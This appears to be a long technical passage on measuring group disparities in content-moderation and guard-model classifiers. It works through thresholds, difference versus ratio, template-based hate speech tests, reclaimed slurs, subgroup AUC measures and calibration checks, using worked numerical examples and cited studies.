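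Difficult test items can make a gap look larger or smaller, depending on whether the auditor reports a difference or a ratio. Suppose the auditor of groups A and B tests only harmless messages with a risk of at least 0.3. The classifier wrongly flags 13 of group A's 55 (24%) and 45 of group B's 150 (30%). With the same classifier and threshold as before, group B's rate is now 1.3 times group A's instead of 3.9 times, but the difference has grown from 4 percentage points to 6.

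In real traffic, difficult items are more common in some groups than in others. Tonneau and colleagues separated hateful tweets from those that were merely offensive, such as insults and swearing that didn't target a protected group. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Where the ratio was higher, offensive tweets made up more of the tweets that the classifiers ranked highest.

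Tonneau and colleagues also compared how the 2024 models performed on real tweets and on HateCheck. Average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, was 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the tweets. The difference in base rates accounts for part of this gap. A classifier that assigned scores at random would have an average precision close to the base rate, which is 69% for the English HateCheck and 0.7% for the tweets.

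### The same sentence about seven groups

Using the same items for every group is one way to stop the mix of items from creating a disparity. Wang and Song did this in September 2026 with the 421 shared HateCheck templates, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. The templates cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Filling in each group's name gives 2,947 statements.

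Four language models labeled the statements: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% on HateCheck as a whole. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: hateful statements labeled correctly and harmless statements labeled correctly.

For each group, Wang and Song then calculated an excess error. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 if it gets it right. The excess error of group g is the average, over all templates, of

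e(t, g) − (the sum of e(t, h) over the other six groups h)/6

If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. The template adds 0.5 if the model also misses the versions about three other groups, and nothing if it misses all seven versions. A sentence that is equally difficult for every group therefore can't create a disparity. Wang and Song calculated the measure separately for hateful and harmless templates.

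In the full test suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, a gap of at least 6.8 percentage points. When the groups were compared on identical templates, the gap was roughly half as large, at 3.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). This remaining gap corresponds to three or four of the 96 harmless templates.

The disparity in missed hate held up better. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 points higher for women (interval 5.4 to 11.2), and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher (2.3 to 6.6). GLM's was 1.6 points higher, and MiniMax showed no clear difference. Röttger and colleagues had seen the same weakness in an older model, which correctly labeled 35% of statements about women and roughly 70% of those about each of the other groups.

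Wang and Song also gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex but not immigration status as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could be due to chance. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 points to 6.7, and some of its explanations mentioned that immigrants weren't on the list.

These results are strong evidence that the group's name changes which sentences some of the models classify as hate, at least among short English sentences. They don't show how large the disparity would be on a platform, where people don't write equal numbers of identical sentences about each group. MiniMax, for example, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quote hate speech to condemn it. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so they caused no disparity in the test. On a platform, a group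 that receives more abuse probably condemns it more often, and the same kind of error would then affect that group more.

### Whether to count reclaimed slurs

Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people were statements containing reclaimed slurs. These statements have no counterpart for most other groups, so the comparison of identical templates leaves them out. Wang and Song attribute the resulting disparity to how the test suite was put together, but acknowledge that flagging these statements does harm.

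Leaving out sentences that apply only to some groups makes sense for testing whether a model applies a different rule when only the group's name changes, but not for measuring how much harmless speech a group loses. Röttger and colleagues point out that a model which flags reclaimed slurs penalizes the communities that hate speech most often targets. A community without reclaimed slurs can't suffer this error, so a test limited to sentences common to all groups will never detect it.

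Putting the reclaimed slurs back in the test doesn't measure the loss correctly either, because their number was a design choice. HateCheck has 19 reclaimed uses of a slur for Black people, and GLM wrongly flagged 8 of them, or 42%. It also wrongly flagged 5 of about 106 other harmless statements about Black people, or 5%. These rates would give an overall false positive rate of about 5% if reclaimed slurs made up 1% of the harmless posts in real traffic, and about 16% if they made up 30%.

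The choice of slurs in a test can also change the disparity it finds. Röttger and colleagues trained two models on different collections of tweets. The first correctly passed 17 of the 19 reclaimed uses of the slur for Black people but flagged all 32 statements that used either of two slurs for gay people. The second flagged all 19 and 30 of the 32. A test that included only the slur for Black people would have missed the first model's errors on the slurs for gay people.

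An auditor should therefore report the result for identical sentences separately from the error rate on reclaimed slurs. A platform can then combine the two using the share of posts in its own traffic that contain reclaimed slurs. The result for identical sentences is evidence about whether the classifier applies a double standard, and the combined figure shows how much harmless speech the group loses.

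### When to expect equal performance

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, ask when a good model should perform equally well on every group. Their answer depends on how the groups differ, which they describe with causal diagrams linking group membership, the model's inputs, and the true label. They tested the theory on simulated data and US census records, not on moderation, but their four basic cases also apply to moderation.

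| How the groups differ | Example in moderation | Equal error rates? | Does a score mean the same risk in both groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: they write different texts, but the same text is equally likely to be harmful | One group writes more borderline messages | Not guaranteed | Yes, for the best possible model |
| Label shift: one has more harmful texts, but harmful texts look alike in both, as do harmless ones | More trolls send the usual abuse | Yes | Not guaranteed |
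| Outcome shift: the same text is more likely to be harmful in one group | A slur is friendly among members and hostile from outsiders | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Presentation shift: harm is equally common but looks different | Each dialect has its own insults | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The last two columns assume that the model doesn't know which group a text belongs to. If it knows and uses this information as well as possible, a given score means the same risk in both groups in all four cases, but equal error rates are no longer guaranteed in any of them.

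The election in the first table is a covariate shift. The arrival of the trolls is a label shift, and it shows why equal error rates have a drawback. After the trolls arrive, 30 of the 42 messages that score 0.6 are harmful, or 71%, so the score now understates the risk. The false positive rate stays the same because the classifier isn't adjusted for the change.

Only label shift guarantees equal error rates, and it rarely fits a comparison between dialects. It requires the harmless texts of both groups to look alike to the model, but dialects differ in wording. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the model can tell from its input which group an item belongs to, the best possible model behaves as it would under covariate shift. For clearly distinct dialects, a given score from an ideal classifier would therefore indicate the same risk in each dialect, but the false positive rates could still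 differ.

They also propose a way to test what explains a gap. The auditor weights the whole dataset so that some characteristic, such as the score, has the same distribution as in one group, then compares the weighted result with that group's own. If all 2,000 messages in the example are weighted to match group B's mix of scores, the weighted false positive rate is 5.5%, the same as group B's. The mix of scores therefore explains the whole gap. This doesn't show that the classifier is accurate, though, because a model that scores messages in a dialect inaccurately could produce the same result.

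All of this assumes that the data represent the population where the platform will use the model. Selection bias breaks that assumption, and its effect depends on how items were selected. If selection depended only on an item's text or group, the best possible model that uses both stays calibrated in the full population. If selection depended on the true label, the model loses its calibration. If it depended on both the label and the group, a score that corresponds to the same risk for both groups in the dataset may correspond to different risks in real traffic, and one that corresponds to different risks in the dataset may correspond to the same risk in real traffic.

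Balancing each group separately is an example of this last kind of selection. To get equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the auditor keeps 90 of group A's 910 harmless messages and 185 of group B's 815. Before balancing, 60% of the messages that score 0.6 are harmful in both groups. After balancing, about 94% of group A's messages with that score are harmful, compared with 87% of group B's, so the platform would seem to be flagging group B's messages at a lower risk.

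An auditor who balanced the set knows the sampling rates and can weight the harmless messages to undo the distortion. That is much harder when the data come from user reports. If group A's members report most of the abuse they see and group B's members report little of it, the dataset will contain different fractions of each group's harmful messages, and the auditor can't work out those fractions from the dataset alone.

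## How a disparity changes when the threshold moves

Moving the threshold changes a disparity even if the messages, their scores and their labels stay the same. Across groups A and B, the messages have only four distinct scores, so three thresholds cover every policy except flagging everything or flagging nothing.

| Threshold | Group A's false positive rate | Group B's false positive rate | Difference | Ratio |
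|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 of 910 = 6.0% | 150 of 815 = 18.4% | 12.4 points | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 13 of 910 = 1.4% | 45 of 815 = 5.5% | 4.1 points | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 910 = 0.11% | 5 of 815 = 0.61% | 0.5 points | 5.6 |

As the threshold rises, the difference between the two groups' false positive rates shrinks, but the ratio of group B's rate to group A's grows. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the difference by almost 90% and raise the ratio from about four to more than five. The platform could therefore truthfully say that it had reduced the disparity, even though a critic using the ratio would be right that the disparity had grown.

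The difference must eventually shrink as the threshold rises, because both rates reach zero once the threshold is above every score. The difference is also zero when the platform flags everything, so it peaks somewhere in between. The ratio grows here because group B has 2.5 times as many harmless messages as group A at a score of 0.3, 3.3 times as many at 0.6 and 5 times as many at 0.9. Raising the threshold removes the scores where the groups differ least. With other risk distributions, the ratio could fall.

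### Difference or ratio

The difference measures the extra burden. Per 1,000 harmless messages from each group, the platform wrongly flags 124 more from group B than from group A at a threshold of 0.2, but only 5 more at 0.8. The ratio measures relative risk, which can matter even when both rates are low, but it becomes unstable when errors are rare. At 0.8, the platform wrongly flags only one message from group A. If it flagged two, the ratio would halve to 2.8 while the difference would barely change, and if it flagged none, the ratio would be undefined.

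An auditor could also compare the shares of harmless messages that get through. US employment regulators make a similar comparison under the four-fifths rule, which treats an acceptance rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of disparate impact (*Fair Enough?*, 2023). At a threshold of 0.2, the platform lets through 81.6% of group B's harmless messages and 94.0% of group A's. The ratio is 87%, so the platform would pass. At 0.8 the ratio is 99.5%, and the platform would pass again, even though group B's false positive rate is 5.6 times group A's at that threshold. *Fair Enough?* quotes a warning that the choice between a difference and a ratio has "an enormous impact on how decisions are affected". Whether an auditor judges a disparity too large depends on which of these numbers they use.

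For missed harm, by contrast, both the difference and the ratio between the groups shrink as the threshold rises, because both miss rates approach 100%. The platform misses 50% of group A's harmful messages and 19% of group B's at a threshold of 0.2, 70% and 43% at 0.5, and 90% and 76% at 0.8.

In other data, the gaps between groups in the two kinds of error can move in opposite directions. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a study of machine learning in general, tested a classifier over a range of thresholds. As the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates fell almost to zero, while the gap in miss rates grew to nearly 100 percentage points. An auditor who checked only false positives would have recommended thresholds at which the classifier missed almost every positive case in one group.

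### When the curves cross

A graph of each group's false positive rate against the threshold shows whether a disparity changes direction as the threshold moves. Group B's curve is above group A's throughout. The result is different for the comparison with group C, introduced earlier. Group C has 800 messages at a risk of 0.05 and 200 at 0.9, and its scores are also calibrated.

| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Group C |
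|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 18.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.61% | 2.6% |

Group C's false positive rate is the same at all three thresholds because all its wrongly flagged messages score 0.9. That rate is the lowest of the three groups' at a threshold of 0.2 and the highest at 0.8. An auditor using a threshold of 0.5 would report that the classifier disadvantages group B compared with group C, while one using 0.8 would report the opposite. The platform treats messages with the same risk alike, so neither auditor has found a double standard.

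Curves cross like this when one group has more borderline harmless messages and the other has more harmless messages that look clearly harmful. Group B's might be heated arguments, and group C's might be threats the writers received and quoted word for word. A study that reports results at only one threshold, as Kim and colleagues did for NSFW-T, doesn't show whether the curves cross.

A gap in the same direction at every threshold is stronger evidence that the groups differ, because the auditor can't have produced it by choosing a convenient threshold. It still isn't evidence of a double standard, because group B is worse off than group A at all three thresholds even though the platform applies the same threshold to both. Camp's condition, described earlier, predicts this pattern even when the scores are perfectly calibrated.

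Conversely, a real double standard can disappear at some thresholds. Suppose writers of another dialect send exact counterparts of group A's 1,000 messages, and the classifier scores some of them too high. Counterparts of messages at 0.3 score 0.5, counterparts of messages at 0.6 score 0.8, and the rest score the same as the originals. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform wrongly flags 6.0% of the harmless counterparts and 1.4% of the harmless originals. At 0.2, it wrongly flags 6.0% of both, so someone who tested only that threshold would miss the double standard.

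The ROC curve wouldn't reveal this double standard. The counterparts' scores are in the same order as the originals', so the two dialects have identical curves, but a shared threshold puts them at different points on the curve. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) notes more generally that ROC curves can overlap despite disparate impacts. Comparing AUCs can also hide the disparity if the ROC curves cross. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) explains that one group's advantage at some thresholds then cancels out the other's advantage elsewhere.

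### A full sweep for African American English

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) used toxic-bert, an older open classifier from Unitary, to score 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English, all from a research collection. The classifier flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold except the extremes. Their average toxicity score was 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the Standard American English tweets. For the narrower category of identity hate, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005.

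Ghimire also built a web tool that lets users move a threshold slider and see how the label changes. A sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scores 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man scores 0.90. At a threshold of 0.7, the tool labels only the second sentence toxic. At 0.6 it labels both toxic, and at 0.95 it labels neither toxic.

The sweep shows that the direction of the dialect gap doesn't depend on the threshold. But the tweets in the two dialects were written by different people and don't match in content, so one set may contain more insults or swearing. They therefore can't support Ghimire's further conclusion that no threshold is fair because one group is always silenced more for saying the same thing in a different dialect.

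Ghimire also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which he acknowledges is not strictly true. His false positive rates are therefore flag rates, which include any toxic tweets the classifier caught correctly. The same assumption would mislead an auditor of groups A and B. At a threshold of 0.2, the platform flags 10% of group A's messages and 30% of group B's. These rates fall to 4% and 15% at 0.5, and to 1% and 5% at 0.8. Group B's curve would be higher at every threshold, as in Ghimire's graph, even though the classifier is calibrated and both groups have the same threshold.

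He kept only tweets that another model assigned to one dialect with a probability above 80%, so the sample may overrepresent tweets with strong dialect features. He also didn't test the classifier's recommended successor. His results could reflect a double standard or a difference in the tweets' content.

### Five commercial services

Most audits don't test a range of thresholds. The largest audit of commercial moderation services, by Hartmann and colleagues, reports error rates at a fixed threshold alongside AUC, so readers can see roughly how much the threshold matters. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, which runs Perspective API. The results therefore describe older versions of these services. According to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will close on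 December 31, 2026.

The audit used four data sets, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, overall and within each group mentioned. Civil Comments contains long comments written by people, and HateXplain contains short texts with explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, such as stereotypes without slurs. A language model wrote the ToxiGen texts. The threshold appears to have been 0.5, the value the researchers report for another part of the audit.

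| Service and data set | Accuracy | AUC | False positive rate | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective on Civil Comments | 87.8% | 97.2% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Perspective on ToxiGen | 61.6% | 82.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Google on Civil Comments | 69.9% | 67.4% | 58.4% | 1.8% |

On ToxiGen, Perspective classified only 61.6% of the texts correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its AUC was 82.9%, so it ranked the texts fairly well, but most of the harmful ones scored below the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues noticed that AUC tended to exceed accuracy across the audit and suggested that threshold settings may have caused some of the errors.

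The two numbers measure different things, so the gap of 21 points overstates what a better threshold could achieve. A minimum gain follows from the geometry of the ROC curve. Let J be the largest difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate at any threshold. The true positive rate can then never be higher than the false positive rate plus J, or higher than 1, which limits the area under the curve:

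AUC ≤ 1/2 + J − J²/2

An AUC of 0.829 means that J is at least 0.415. In a balanced data set, the best possible accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so some threshold would have given an accuracy of at least 70.7%. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts followed bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy would have been about 75%. A different threshold could therefore have removed more than a fifth of Perspective's errors on ToxiGen, but it would also have raised the false positive rate from 1.2%.

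Other failures in the audit had little to do with the threshold. ToxiGen contained 200 harmful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. A version of AUC for this group was 49%, about what random scores would give. Raising the threshold would have reduced the wrongful flags, but it would probably have let harmful texts through at about the same rate as harmless ones.

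Hartmann and colleagues recommend that vendors stop leaving the choice of threshold entirely to customers. They want vendors to provide detailed tutorials, suggested thresholds for specific uses, and warnings about what a model wasn't trained to detect, such as implicit hate. Perspective's documentation already explained how to interpret a score of 0.7 versus 0.9, but most other services offered little help. They also warn that human review may not correct a badly chosen threshold, because moderators tend to trust the model's recommendation.

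### Default and shared thresholds

Even a common default such as 0.5 may be far from the best threshold. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested 20 safety models on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For three of the models, they varied the threshold and calculated the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. For two models trained specifically to detect harm, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Changing the threshold had little effect on the third, the general-purpose Gemma-3 27B, which tended to flag too much.

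A customer who used either of the first two at 0.5 would miss harm that the model could have caught. But 0.1 may not be the right threshold for a platform, because F1 depends on the base rate and much of the test material was about half harmful. A low threshold that works well in such a test can produce mostly false positives when harm is rare.

Choosing each group's threshold by F1 can create a double standard. For group A, F1 is 47% at a threshold of 0.2 and 42% at 0.5, while for group B it is 62% at 0.2 and 63% at 0.5. A platform that picked the threshold with the higher F1 for each group would use 0.2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. It would then flag a message with a score of 0.3 from group A but not from group B, although the risk is the same.

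A single threshold can also flag some kinds of safe text much more often than others. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that learns what safe text looks like from a language model's internal activity and flags whatever is unusual. The detector sorts texts into clusters and scores each text by its distance from the center of its cluster. For LLaMA3-8B, they set a threshold that flagged 5% of safe texts overall. Among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe texts, this threshold flagged none of the safe texts in 71 clusters and more than half of them in 7.

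These clusters come from the model's internal features and don't correspond to dialects or topics, so the result doesn't measure a disparity between groups of people. It does show how much variation an overall false positive rate can hide. The variation arose because the score measures how unusual a text is and its scale differed from cluster to cluster, not because some clusters had more borderline texts.

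The detector also flagged harmless text more often when it was of a kind absent from the training data. With thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar safe texts, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on which of six language models it was used with. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for half of the familiar safe texts and for 1% of both the harmful and the unfamiliar ones, the rate for unfamiliar texts fell to 4.1% or less. They warn that simply loosening the threshold to reduce wrongful flags would also catch less harmful text.

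*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares recognizable groups, in this case languages, on a task other than safety classification. The researchers sent 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity and asked them to identify what the user wanted. They accepted an answer automatically only if its probability was at least 0.9. OpenAI's model correctly identified a request for the time in English (0.98), Swahili (0.52) and Javanese (0.30), but only the English answer met the threshold.

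Among requests that a service answered correctly in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. In a smaller sample with OpenAI's model, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 increased the number of languages with detectably lower coverage than English from 9 to 35.

When Yao and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each language so that about 5% of accepted answers would be wrong, English still had 17 to 19 points more coverage than the average of the other languages. The services were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in those languages, and moving a threshold can't improve that. Translating the requests into English first reduced the original gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. If moderation scores behave similarly, which this study didn't test, a filter that flags only when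 it is very confident would miss more harm in languages other than English.

### When the threshold stays put and the model changes

A classifier's operating point can change even when its threshold stays the same, if the vendor or the operator updates the underlying model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the language model with an updated version, and changed nothing else.

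In 10 of 18 cases, the false positive rate at least doubled. In one it fell by more than half, and in the other 7 it stayed within a factor of two. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the researchers replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. AUC, which measures ranking quality, fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, so checking it would not have revealed the increase. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, and the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%.

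Eight of the ten increases occurred in the first half of the study, where nearly all the updates turned a basic model into one that follows instructions. Operators probably make that switch less often than they install a newer version of the same product. In the second half, which mostly covered later updates, six of nine cases stayed within a factor of two. Shire and Kim caution that they also fed prompts to the models differently in the two halves, so they can't attribute the contrast to the kind of update.

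The study didn't compare groups, but this kind of drift would change a disparity too. Suppose that after an update, every message from groups A and B that used to score 0.3 scored 0.5. With the threshold still at 0.5, the false positive rate would rise from 1.4% to 6.0% for group A and from 5.5% to 18.4% for group B. The difference between the groups would triple and the ratio would fall from 3.9 to 3.0, so an audit done before the update would no longer describe the system, even though the messages and the platform's policy hadn't changed.

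Shire and Kim found a way to correct the overall false positive rate without new labels. In the nine cases from the first half, they ran harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. This brought the average false positive rate to within 4% of its target. An operator who cares about disparities would also have to check the rate in each group. If an update raises scores in only one dialect, a reset based on all harmless prompts makes the filter more lenient for the other dialects and can still leave that one with more false positives than before.

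## Measures that use the whole score: ranking and calibration by group

A disparity can grow, shrink or reverse as the threshold moves, so many researchers prefer measures that need no threshold. They usually choose AUC, which measures how often a harmful item scores higher than a harmless one. To study a disparity with AUC, an auditor must decide which group's harmful items to compare with which group's harmless items.

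### From pinned AUC to three separate AUCs

In 2018 the Jigsaw team behind Perspective API proposed a measure called pinned AUC. The auditor mixes one group's items with an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set, then calculates the AUC of the mixture. The same team warned against the measure a year later in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). The paper showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, and that the weights depend on how many harmful and harmless items the group has, so the result changes with the group's base rate.

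They demonstrated this on an early version of Perspective's toxicity model, using a test set in which half the sentences containing each identity term were toxic. Pinned AUC for sentences containing the word "gay" was 0.87. When they deleted half of the harmless sentences with that word, pinned AUC rose to 0.91, so the model looked less biased although it had not changed.

The team recommended reporting the parts of the average separately. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) call the group under study the subgroup (B in the table) and everything else the background (A).

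| Measure | Harmful items from | Harmless items from | Usual reading of a low value | Value for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | B | B | The model can't tell harmful from harmless within B | 0.85 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | A | B | B's harmless items score too high | 0.67 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | B | A | B's harmful items score too low | 0.89 |

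These measures don't depend on the base rate the way pinned AUC does. If trolls sent group B more of the usual abuse, its BPSN AUC wouldn't change, because the only messages from group B that the measure uses are harmless ones.

These AUC measures work well when every group has similar sentences. In the 2019 tests on simple template sentences, the early Perspective model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for the word "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word almost perfectly, but more often than not it scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences without the word. The word itself probably caused this, because the templates left little room for other differences in content. A later version, trained to reduce this bias, raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91.

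Real comments are harder to interpret. Of the 1.8 million comments the team released, 8% were toxic, compared with 14% of those mentioning women and 28% of those mentioning gay people. Groups of comments with such different toxicity rates probably also differ in their share of borderline cases.

### Calibrated scores with a low BPSN AUC

Group B's BPSN AUC comes from pairing each of group A's 90 harmful messages with each of B's 815 harmless ones, which makes 73,350 pairs. The harmful message scores higher in 33,120 pairs, and the two tie in 32,580. Counting each tie as half a pair gives 49,410, or 67% of the pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

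Every score in the example equals the message's true risk, in both groups, so nothing has pushed B's scores up. Yet an auditor who saw a BPSN AUC of 0.67 and a BNSP AUC of 0.89 would normally conclude that the classifier had done so. Borkan and colleagues write that variation in these AUCs across groups "likely indicates a problematic bias".

Much of the shortfall comes from group A alone. Half of A's harmful messages get the lowest score, 0.05, because the classifier can't distinguish them from everyday chat. Even when all of A's harmful messages are compared only with A's own harmless messages, the AUC is just 0.73. The rest of the shortfall arises because group B has more borderline harmless messages, which correctly receive higher scores.

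The same team's average equality gap also has this weakness. It compares subgroup and background items within the harmless or harmful class, and equals one half minus the probability that a background item scores higher than a subgroup item. A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher. Group B's gap is 0.06 for harmless messages and 0.18 for harmful ones, which looks like an upward shift in its scores for both classes.

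These measures don't use a threshold, but they are still subject to infra-marginality because each one averages over all of a group's harmful or harmless items. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore count AUC among the measures that differ between groups whenever their risk distributions differ.

### The example with miscalibrated scores

Now suppose the classifier overstates the risk of messages in group B's dialect. The messages, their true risks and group A's scores stay the same.

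| True risk | Score in group A | Score in group B | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Neither group |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Only B |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Both groups |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Both groups |

The platform still uses one threshold, but in effect it now applies a double standard, flagging B's messages at a true risk of 0.3 and A's only at 0.6.

| Group B | Calibrated scores | Miscalibrated scores |
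|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| False positive rate at 0.5 | 5.5% | 18.4% |
| True positive rate at 0.5 | 57% | 81% |
| Precision at 0.5 | 70% | 50% |

Subgroup AUC can't detect the problem, because B's messages are still in the same order. BPSN AUC falls sharply, but an auditor who sees only the 0.44 doesn't know how low it would have been with accurate scores. The auditor can find out by correcting each group's scores against the labels and recalculating BPSN AUC. Here it would rise to 0.67, so miscalibration explains the drop from 0.67 to 0.44, and the risk distributions explain the rest of the shortfall.

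### Checking calibration near the threshold

A more direct check is to take messages with the same score from both groups and count how many are harmful in each group. At a score of 0.6, group A has 18 harmful messages out of 30 (60%), while group B has 45 out of 150 (30%). Scores near the threshold matter most because a small error there can change the decision.

The check needs a fair number of labels. With the numbers above, the 95% interval for the 30-point gap runs from about 11 to 49 points. To distinguish a 10-point gap from chance, an auditor would need around 200 labeled messages from each group near that score. Several posts by one writer provide less information than the same number by different people. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), which tests detectors of faked video, handles a similar problem by resampling by person instead of by frame, because its test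 frames show only 70 people.

Most studies summarize calibration in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts items into bins by score, takes the absolute difference between the average score and the actual share of harmful items in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of items. In the miscalibrated example, the error at a score of 0.6 is 0.30, but B's ECE is only 0.10 because the average includes many everyday messages that score far from the threshold, where the error is smaller.

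ECE also tends to be too high in small groups. If a bin holds five messages that all score 0.5, the share of harmful ones can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so the bin's measured error is at least 10 points even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated. This noise can make a small group look worse calibrated than a large one when it isn't.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, uses a measure that needs no bins and separates the size of an error from the evidence for it. The measure compares the predicted and actual numbers of harmful items in every possible range of scores, takes the largest difference, and divides it by the total number of items. Group B's miscalibrated scores predict 287.5 harmful messages, but there are 185, so the measure is 0.10.

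To judge whether chance could explain this, they divide it by

σ = √(Σ f(1 − f)) / n

where f is each item's score and n is the number of items. For group B, σ is 0.011 and the ratio is 9.5, while a calibrated classifier would average about 1.6. If the auditor had only 100 messages in the same proportions, the measure would still be 0.10 but the ratio would be 3, which is much weaker evidence.

All of this assumes the auditor already suspects a particular group. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025) describes a test that searches all the subgroups in a data set for miscalibration, so the auditor doesn't have to list them in advance.

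### What calibration misses

A classifier that ignores useful information can be calibrated in every group and still treat one of them badly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare this to redlining, in which banks refused loans to people in certain neighborhoods. A bank could estimate risk from an applicant's neighborhood alone, leaving out income and credit history. Its scores would be calibrated if minority and majority applicants from the same neighborhood defaulted equally often, but it would turn away creditworthy people who lived in neighborhoods with high default rates.

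Suppose the classifier can tell only whether a message in group B's dialect is heated. B has 300 messages with a true risk of 0.3 or more, and half of them are harmful, so the classifier gives all 300 a score of 0.5. That score is perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.5 flags all 300, including 150 harmless ones, and B's false positive rate is 18.4%, the same as with the miscalibrated scores.

The drop in subgroup AUC from 0.85 to 0.81 is a hint, but a group's AUC can also be low because its messages are hard for anyone to judge. A better check is whether speakers of the dialect, or a model trained on more of it, could separate the 300 messages further. The designers needn't have had bad intentions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that omitting an important predictor through inexperience can have the same effect as omitting it out of malice.

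In moderation, the missing information is often the author's identity. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities whether they would report posts containing a slur against their own group if the author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for an outsider than to those for a group member. A classifier given only the text must assign the same score in both cases. The study was small and the annotators often disagreed, so even knowing the author's identity wouldn't settle every case.

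### How well calibrated current models are

Many companies now screen prompts and replies with guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of 13 guard models on seven English test sets. The table gives ECE in percentage points for five of them, including the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard.

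| Guard model | Average | Best test set | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9 | 16.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 2.1 | 23.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 2.5 | 21.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 26.9 |

The spread between test sets matters more for disparities than the averages do. WildGuard did worst on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, and wrongly flagged 23% of them. If one group writes more of the kind of text a model misjudges, the model's scores will be less reliable for that group.

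Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four guard models with six older general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The guards were better calibrated on average. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of all a model's scores by the same number, reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. For Gemma-2-9B the divisor was about 6, so a score of 0.9 became 0.59.

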